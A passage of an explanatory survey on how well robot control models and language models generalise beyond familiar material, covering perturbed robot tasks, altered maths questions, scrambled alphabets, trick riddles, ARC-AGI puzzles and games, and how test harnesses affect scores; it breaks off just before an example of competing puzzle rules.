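Robot controllers now start from much broader training. A vision-language-action model typically builds on a network trained on large collections of pictures and text, then learns from recorded demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Many of these models succeed more than 95% of the time on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO tests models on the same tasks they trained on, with objects moved too slightly to see.

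*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the tasks in seven ways. The model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1% of the time on the original tasks and 92.4% with new background textures, but only 59.7% when the camera moved and 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose. The success rate of another model, π0, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a moved camera and 6.6% with a new starting pose. Not all of these changes were small, since the camera could move to twice its original distance from the scene. But Zhou and colleagues found that shifting an object by more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units reduced the success rates of both π0 and OpenVLA, an earlier version of OpenVLA-OFT, to zero.

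Rewording the instructions made less difference, and OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points. Fei and colleagues suspected that the model was not using the instructions. Its success on one group of tasks hardly changed when they left the instruction blank. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. Zhou and colleagues saw models make the usual movements in response to a string of random letters, and reach for a bottle that was no longer there. Evidently, a model can pass a test with reworded instructions because it doesn't use them.

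Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen. π0 succeeded on 53.6% of the tasks in 2025, and its successor, π0.5, succeeded on 84.6% in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). But models still do worse on the altered tasks than on the originals. In *RoboSeed* (2026), ABot-M0 succeeded on 96.75% of the original tasks and 80.0% of the altered ones. The model in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) lost 14.9 to 23.0 points, depending on the group of tasks.

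### Does varied training give the general skill?

Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes. They produced these demonstrations with the same automated system that generated the test scenes. The table compares the retrained model with two models from October 2026, ABot-M0 and the one in *ΔWAM* (2026).

| Model | All altered tasks | Moved camera | New starting pose |
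|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT before retraining (Fei and colleagues) | 67.9% | 55.6% | 21.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT after retraining (Fei and colleagues) | 79.5% | 92.8% | 30.3% |
| ABot-M0 (*RoboSeed*) | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| ΔWAM (*ΔWAM*) | 87.8% | 60.9% | 96.2% |

Retraining nearly solved the camera problem but did little for the starting pose. ΔWAM does well with a changed starting pose but poorly with a moved camera. A model that had learned a general way to locate its arm and the objects should handle both changes, so high scores on only one suggest that these models have become robust to particular kinds of change. A model can rank well overall despite such a weakness. The model introduced in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* came fourth of fourteen on LIBERO-Plus but succeeded only 9.8% of the time with a moved camera.

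Changing how a model represents its movements can help it handle a moved camera or a new starting pose. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses movements relative to a frame of reference chosen from what it observes, instead of in fixed coordinates. Like the Schema Network's rules about objects, this frame of reference lets the same action carry over to a new layout. The model succeeded 69.7% of the time with a moved camera and 66.0% with a new starting pose.

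Broader pretraining also helps with more than one kind of change. Zhou and colleagues note that π0.5 is larger than the other models they tested and learned from more diverse data. When they moved the objects in one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never did. It also tolerated displacements of up to about 0.4 units, but beyond that its success rate fell to zero as well. Pretraining had widened the range of positions it could handle without giving it a method that worked for every position. The comparison can't separate the effect of the larger network from that of the more diverse data.

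Training on more variants becomes harder when changes occur together. Suppose moving the camera leaves a model with 80% of its usual successes, and changing the light leaves it with 70%. If the two effects were independent, the model would keep 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% under both. Fei and colleagues made this kind of comparison for pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, and success was consistently lower than independence predicts. A developer who has trained a model on each kind of change separately therefore can't assume that it will cope with two at once, and seven kinds of change make 21 possible pairs.

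## What happens when a language model meets a familiar question that has been altered?

Because a language model can receive a whole problem as text, researchers can take a question it answers well and change one detail at a time. Some changes, such as a new name, a new number or an irrelevant remark, leave the method of solution the same, so the model should do equally well. Other changes make the usual answer wrong, so the model should give a different one. A model that relies on a question's resemblance to questions in its training text can fail both tests. The same method works with ciphers and with arithmetic in unusual number bases.

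Altering a familiar question can lower a model's average score. It can also cause the model to get one version right and an equivalent version wrong, even if the average stays the same.

### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They set conditions on what could fill the blanks so that the answers stayed sensible (a whole number of kiwis, for instance). A program filled in every template 50 times, producing 50 test sets of 100 questions. The researchers tested 25 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

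Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in grade-school maths questions from the GSM8K benchmark and tested language models on the new versions. Gemma2-9B, a small open model, scored 87% on the original questions and averaged 79.1% on the new ones. GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%, and o1-preview from 96% to 92.7%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data.

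These drops are uncertain because the original scores are imprecise. If a model gets 80% of such questions right, its score on a single set of 100 has a standard error of 4 points. Ivanova and colleagues objected that the study's significance test did not account for this. Mirzadeh and colleagues disagree about the right test, but accept that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was above the middle of the new scores. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each model had answered different questions, because the 100 originals they all answered may have had easier numbers.

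The instability is easier to establish. Suppose a model gets a share pᵢ of the versions of question i right. If someone picks two versions at random, the chance that the model gets one right and the other wrong is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If results on different questions are independent, the standard deviation s of the model's scores across the 50 sets satisfies

s² = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / 100².

For GPT-4o, s was 1.87 points, or 0.0187, so the sum is about 3.5. The average chance that it solves one version of a question and fails another is then 2 × 3.5 / 100 = 7%, or about one pair of versions in fourteen, even though its average score hardly moved. For Gemma2-9B, with s = 2.99 points, the chance is 18%. A model that got the same questions right whatever the names and numbers would have had the same score on all 50 sets. The researchers had GPT-4o choose its most likely next word every time, so nearly all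 of the variation in its results must come from the changes to the questions. People make slips too, but the study has no human scores for comparison.

### A remark that changes nothing

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added to each question a remark that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

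| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

These drops are far too large to be due to chance. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question, without the remark, helped some models but made little difference to others.

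Some of the loss may be due to ambiguity, since readers of a school maths problem expect every sentence to matter. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". A person might well subtract the donated items, as both o1 models did. Ambiguity is a weaker excuse for other mistakes. Another question asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies that come to $291 at current prices, and includes the detail that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

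Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review uses the kiwi problem as an example of how today's AI systems fail, but these scores come from models released by 2024. Even among those models, the remark lowered scores by anywhere from 15 points for o1-preview to 63 for Phi-3-mini. We can't tell from these scores how much newer models lose, if anything.

### Alphabets in a different order

Researchers have tested newer models on letter-string puzzles. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than university students on most types of puzzle like this. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, checked whether GPT-3's success depended on the familiar alphabet.

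One of the altered alphabets swaps b and u, so it begins "a u c d e" and has b between t and v. Suppose "a u c d" changes to "a u c e", and the task is to change "q r s t" in the same way. The first change replaced the last letter, d, with the next letter in this alphabet, e. The letter after t is now b, so the answer is "q r s b". Anyone who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer "q r s u".

Lewis and Mitchell altered letter-string puzzles by reordering between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or by replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse as the alphabet became less familiar, and did worst with symbols. The contrast was weaker on harder puzzles, such as those where the second string runs backwards, because people did badly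 on them too.

Some changes barely affected the models. Lewis and Mitchell also used grids of digits in which the solver must find the missing entry. Replacing the digits with symbols lowered GPT-4's score from 81% to 79%. Moving the gap from the bottom right corner to a random place lowered it from 81% to 48%, while people's scores rose from 72% to 77%.

In another of their tests, GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. In the data from an earlier study, it was right on 16 of 18 problems when the correct story came first and on 11 of the same 18 when that story came second. Its answer therefore depended on the order of the choices on at least five problems. Lewis and Mitchell also found a strong order effect for GPT-4 in their own experiment, but none in people.

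Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models might be capable of the analogical reasoning but bad at counting along an unfamiliar alphabet. When GPT-4 could write and run code to count positions, it solved the scrambled puzzles at roughly the human level. Applying Firestone's distinction between performance and competence requires this kind of check.

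Counting does not explain everything. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave simple letter-string puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. Each attempted the same types of puzzle with the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of keyboard symbols, which they could see throughout.

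| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o scored 23 points higher than the children on the Latin puzzles but 19 points lower on the symbol puzzles. Stevenson and colleagues then asked the models to name the symbols before and after a given one. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the puzzles fell when the alphabet changed. It could find the neighbouring symbol when asked directly, but often didn't when that was one step in an analogy.

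The researchers limited the models' answers to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room to write out intermediate steps. The limit was the same for every alphabet, so it can't by itself explain the difference in results between alphabets, but writing out steps may matter more when the alphabet is new.

A test from November 2026 suggests that the drop has almost vanished for at least one model. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five recent models 1,200 puzzles each in a scrambled alphabet. In half of the puzzles, the relevant letters were next to each other in the alphabet, and in the other half they were two places apart.

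| Model | Adjacent letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Long and colleagues did not test the ordinary alphabet, so they could not measure how much scrambling it lowered the models' scores. Because no score can exceed 100%, scrambling can have lowered GPT-5.4's score by at most 0.8 points on the puzzles with adjacent letters and 2.7 on the others. The other models scored low enough that the drop could have been large, but the results don't establish whether there was one. For comparison, people in an earlier study solved 51.5% of the puzzles with letters two places apart.

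Accuracy differed sharply between some types of puzzle, which the averages don't show. With letters two places apart, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of the puzzles that required replacing a wrong letter in a sequence, and Kimi-K3 only 48%. Long and colleagues used just one scrambled alphabet, so even GPT-5.4's result may not hold for all others. That result also depends on how much reasoning the model does. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on the puzzles with adjacent letters.

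### Riddles without the trick

The alphabet puzzles change the material but keep the method. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the method instead, by altering a few words in each of 30 riddles from the internet so that the trick no longer applied. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The stock explanation is that Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, the next day, so there is nothing to explain.

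Nine models answered each riddle and its altered version ten times, and 100 adults at Princeton University each answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones. The models averaged 84.9% correct on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while the people averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if the trick were still there.

| Model | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
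|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |

People who read the same words mostly gave the plain answer, even though asking "How is this possible?" about something ordinary could suggest a trick. The researchers also scored the altered riddles fairly generously, accepting some inventive answers if they were logically valid.

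Fascendini and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the riddles by giving them the first 40% of each one and asking for the rest word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Across the models, the better a model could complete a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This suggests that the memorised answer interfered with solving the altered version. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised just as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still scored 86% on the altered ones, so memorising a riddle doesn't always prevent a model from solving its altered version.

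The drop had shrunk to 10 points for one model by June 2026, but newer models from other developers had not improved. GPT-5.4, for example, did no better than the older GPT-4.1. All nine models answered without extended reasoning, and the instructions asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. GPT-5.4 scored nearly perfectly on the scrambled alphabet when it reasoned at length, but the riddle study does not show whether longer reasoning would also help it with altered riddles.

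### Walking to the car wash

Some everyday questions resemble a common type of question even though nobody has altered a particular original. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, April 2026) describes one from Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka. Weeraman told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk, which is good advice for most errands over that distance but would leave the car behind.

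A version about a car wash became a popular informal test. In February 2026, a developer posting as felix089 reported in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* that 11 of the 53 models answered correctly on a single run, but only five were right every time when the question was repeated ten times. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, so its answer varied even with identical wording.

Many other models were consistently wrong. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on six phrasings each of the car wash question and two similar ones, about a petrol station and a tyre shop. Six of the models preferred walking on all six car wash phrasings, and they got only 9 of their 108 answers right across the three questions. Rewording the question is a poor way to detect this kind of failure, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

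The researchers also varied the distance to the car wash and, for comparison, to a coffee shop. As the coffee shop got farther away, the models' preference correctly shifted from walking to driving. Their preference for the car wash followed a curve of the same shape, shifted somewhat towards driving. The models weighed the need to bring the car against the short distance, when that need should have decided the answer.

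The right instructions can prevent the mistake, but they can fail when they are part of a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question alone twenty times, and it never gave the right answer. When the instructions made it state the situation and the task before deciding, it was right 85% of the time. In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same instructions produced the right answer in all 100 trials when used alone, but in only 0% to 30% of trials when they were part of a longer set of instructions like those in a commercial product.

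Metz quotes the economist Alex Imas as saying that "the valleys in the technology are closing", and notes that many weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 have gone. This one remained in July 2026. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 1,145 questions that seem to call for a calculation or a plan but describe an impossible task, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres under water. A model passed only if it pointed out the problem and did not go on to produce a plan anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of twelve models, with 54.8%, up from 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, up from 41.2% for GPT-5.4.

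These scores do not measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote questions that a strong model answered correctly and kept those it got wrong. The small gains from one version to the next are more informative, because both models in each pair were tested on the same questions. The models also often detected what was wrong. On 44% of the questions, GLM-5.1's output mentioned the problem, but the model still carried out the task. When Wu and colleagues asked about the relevant fact in such cases without the surrounding task, the models could often supply it.

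## How well do the newest models handle puzzles unlike any they have seen?

An altered riddle still resembles something in a language model's training text. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published a test designed to avoid such resemblance. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the accompanying paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined general intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how well it performs any particular task. By this definition, someone who plays passable chess after ten games may be more intelligent than a program that plays better but needed millions of games.

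### A few grids and a hidden rule

Each task in Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), includes a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Language models usually receive the grids as numbers, with each number standing for a colour.

In this very small example, each grid is a single row and 0 marks an empty cell. In the first pair, 3 0 0 becomes 0 0 3. The rule could be to reverse the row, to move the coloured cell two places to the right, or to slide it to the right-hand end. In the second pair, 0 0 5 0 becomes 0 0 0 5. Reversing the row would give 0 5 0 0, and moving the cell two places would push it off the grid, so of these three rules only sliding fits both pairs. The new grid 0 7 0 0 0 should therefore become 0 0 0 0 7.

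Real tasks use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Their rules involve only basic ideas, such as objects and simple geometry, so facts about the world don't help. Every task has its own rule, and the tasks used for official scoring are secret, so a list of stored answers doesn't help either. (A correct grid doesn't prove that the solver found the intended rule, because a different rule may give the same grid.)

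### Scores on the grid puzzles

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop's ARC Prize Foundation began an annual competition with much larger prizes. Test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples in each new task before the network answers, reached 53.5% that year. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3-preview, an early reasoning model, scored about 88%. The foundation credits the reasoning for this jump, since language models without it still did poorly on these tasks in March 2026.

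The foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The format is the same, but the rules combine several steps, and a task takes people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24.03%, using a model with 4 billion weights and artificially generated practice tasks. Larger commercial models, which the competition doesn't allow, had scored higher by the end of the year. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reported 45% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, at $77.16 per task, and 54% for a system from the company Poetiq, at $30.57.

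The foundation published the results of the 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the hidden tasks and that four teams passed 85%. Entries had to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. In that entry, several copies of an open language model each wrote programs to transform the grids and tested them on the examples. Another step checked and revised their answers.

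### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. Each game starts with an easy level that introduces the basics, and in later levels the player has to combine what they have learned.

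The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for its competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation included a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by people, which is true by this standard, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily solve them all.

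Because Chollet's definition concerns efficiency, the score depends on how many actions a player takes, including those spent working out the rules. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for the level is

(h/a)²,

with h/a capped at 1.15. The figure for h comes from a middling performer among the people who finished the level. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores (10/100)² = 1%, and one that takes twice as many as the person scores 25%. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

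Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A model that finishes three levels with twice the person's actions and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25% = 10%, so a model can finish most of a game's levels and still score low. A score of 62.7% could come from finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the person, or from matching the person on most levels and failing some of the last ones.

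When the foundation released the games, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined the reasoning of two later models. Most often, they correctly identified a local effect, such as a key that rotated an object, but were wrong about how the game worked as a whole. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

### Why one model gets two scores

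Sol's 7.8% puzzled OpenAI's staff because the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. A language model by itself keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to supply whatever the model needs from earlier requests.

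*OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the two faults that OpenAI found. First, the foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol had its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages, so Sol also lost its early observations.

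OpenAI turned on two settings in its developer interface. One keeps the model's private reasoning between actions. The other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

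The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The comparison is unreliable because Sol's score comes from the public games, which the foundation made easier than the hidden ones. But Chollet accepted OpenAI's main point. He considered general-purpose settings fair if they were available to all customers and not developed for ARC-AGI-3, and he ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format.

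ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra on hidden games with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. The model reached 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, which retains reasoning and uses compaction.

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's harness |
|---|---|---|
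| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not tested on the hidden games |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | no score reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score reported |

The last three rows are from Faisal's December report. The ranking of two models can depend on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% with any harness that ARC Prize accepts. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra's like-for-like figure is 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score.

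Astra's results also varied with how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. With the standard harness, the score fell from 62.7% at the highest setting to 38.6% at the medium one. With OpenAI's harness, it stayed above 98% at both, and Constantin reports 96.7% with reasoning switched off. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to retain, so much of the high score is probably due to the fuller record of the game. A model that has lost the record can partly compensate by reasoning more each turn.

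After OpenAI identified and removed an obstacle, most of Astra's remaining failures went away. The standard score is a fair measure of how well a model performs with poor notes, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model can learn a game.

A harness can also do part of the solving. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built one called Schema, which is unrelated to the Schema Network that played Breakout. It makes the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. Sol reached 95.35% with this harness, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached about 99%. These scores are for the public games only, and the researchers reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

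The foundation has evidence that such help may not carry over to other games. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without that harness. The harness supplied a strategy that worked in some games but did not help in others.

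### Evidence that models can learn new rules

Astra's results are hard to explain as recall. The foundation designed each game to differ from existing video games and from its other games. To check for games that were probably too similar, it looked for a single program that could play two of them and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions together. The hidden games also share few mechanics with the public ones, so a model that had memorised the 25 public games would still have to discover the hidden games' rules.

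Astra also discovered them quickly, taking fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. R&D World reports that this figure covers the levels Astra completed in a run with OpenAI's harness at the highest reasoning setting. On those levels, it averaged 51.7% fewer moves. Random trial and error could not produce such results, because each exploratory move counts against the player.

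ARC Prize's account of how Astra played also supports this explanation. The model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. In one game, it noted the current level, the position of a rotating hub, the lengths of the moving parts and what each control did. Models in the spring had failed mostly because they made correct observations but combined them into a false picture of the game. Astra did roughly what the Schema harness had forced earlier models to do, but without being prompted.

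The model itself must have improved, because better memory cannot account for the whole gain. Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games with its reasoning retained, while Astra scored 62.7% on the harder hidden games with a worse memory, consisting only of its own notes.

According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI). His foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of neural networks, was also impressed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he regarded Astra's notes as a vindication. He thought the key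 unknown was how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

The 96% measures only how efficiently Astra used actions. The foundation chose not to count time, computation or data, although it recognises that they are resources too. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human players $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, or roughly $13 to $16 per game, plus $5 for each game solved. Costs like Astra's have been falling fast, but in September 2026 it was still much cheaper to have a person learn a new game.

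### Evidence that developers trained for the format

A model can also do well on new puzzles because it has practised a huge number of similar ones. The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. It says a developer could ask a model to invent and solve puzzles in the ARC format, check the solutions with a program, train the model on the reasoning that succeeded, and repeat the process. After millions of puzzles, a hidden task is probably similar to one the model has practised, so the model has much less to learn during the test.

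As evidence, the foundation cites the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC data files use 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The test instructions mentioned neither ARC nor this colour code, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. It had clearly seen ARC puzzles in training, but this doesn't show how much of its score came from that exposure. The public puzzles and many discussions of them are on the web, so the model could have learned the code without any special practice, and knowing the code doesn't help much in finding a puzzle's rule.

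Very small networks provide better evidence that practice with the format can raise scores. One with about 7 million weights reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's 2025 awards announcement. Another, with 76 million weights and no earlier training, scored 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, above the previous year's winning score on the hidden tasks. Networks like these are trained only on puzzles, so specialised training must be enough to solve a fair share of the tasks. The skill doesn't carry over well, though. The 7-million-weight network scored only about 8% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but longer chains of rules.

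The change from grid puzzles to games in March 2026 also suggested that the models' skill was narrow. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 45% on ARC-AGI-2, but the company's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. If solving the grid puzzles had required a general ability to learn rules, the newer model would probably have done better on the games. The test's design weakens this evidence, because the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning and the scoring severely penalizes wasted moves. Models from the same year scored high with other harnesses, which suggests that some of the ability was already there.

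There is little direct evidence either way for the games. A developer could generate thousands of games in the style of the 25 public ones and train a model to explore them efficiently. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to keep such systems off its official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. The hidden games differ from the public ones by design, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much they differ from Astra's training data. Marcus complained that outsiders know little about how the system works.

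The competition entries are more open than the commercial models. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. It tried short series of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. One of its two selected submissions used weights that Frieder had further trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. He attributes the results to many complementary choices rather than any single component. His system combined learning during the test with preparation for it, and the commercial models may well do the same.

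Even if Astra had practised extensively on similar games, it still had to work out each hidden game's rules from a small number of moves. That is a real form of systematic generalisation and more than earlier models could do. But the amount of practice matters under Chollet's definition, because a skill built up over millions of similar games is weaker evidence of how efficiently a system would learn something of a different kind. ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI, and noted that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems in the world.

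A new format would help distinguish general learning from practice if models take the test before developers can train for it and use a harness that preserves their memory. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, whose tasks will require inventing new ideas, in the first quarter of 2027. A low score would be ambiguous, since a model might learn rules well but be bad at inventing ideas. A high score in the first few days would be much harder to attribute to practice.

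## Does a high score on abstract puzzles show a grasp of the rule?

A model can get an ARC grid right by using a rule other than the intended one. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their rule along with their answer to see how often this happens.

The researchers used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in the ARC format that Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published in 2023. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people, and each is about one of 16 basic concepts, such as "above and below" or "inside and outside". Each concept has ten tasks and each task has three test grids, which makes 480 items. The researchers tested three reasoning models from 2025, which received the grids as numbers, with each number standing for a colour. The human results came from the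 2023 study, whose participants saw the grids as pictures.

With one attempt per item, o3 got 77.1% right and people got 73%, so o3 matched people when judged by answers alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.2%, although Claude's score rises to 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong format count.

### Removing the top and bottom objects

In one ConceptARC task, the solver must remove the highest and lowest of several coloured objects. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude gave the same rule in other words.

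Gemini's rule was to sort the objects from smallest to largest, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This worked on all the demonstrations, but only because the top and bottom objects happened to come first in that order. It gave the wrong answer on the test grid. o3's rule, to remove every object of the smallest size, did not fit all the demonstrations.

Some made-up grids with three objects show how the rules come apart:

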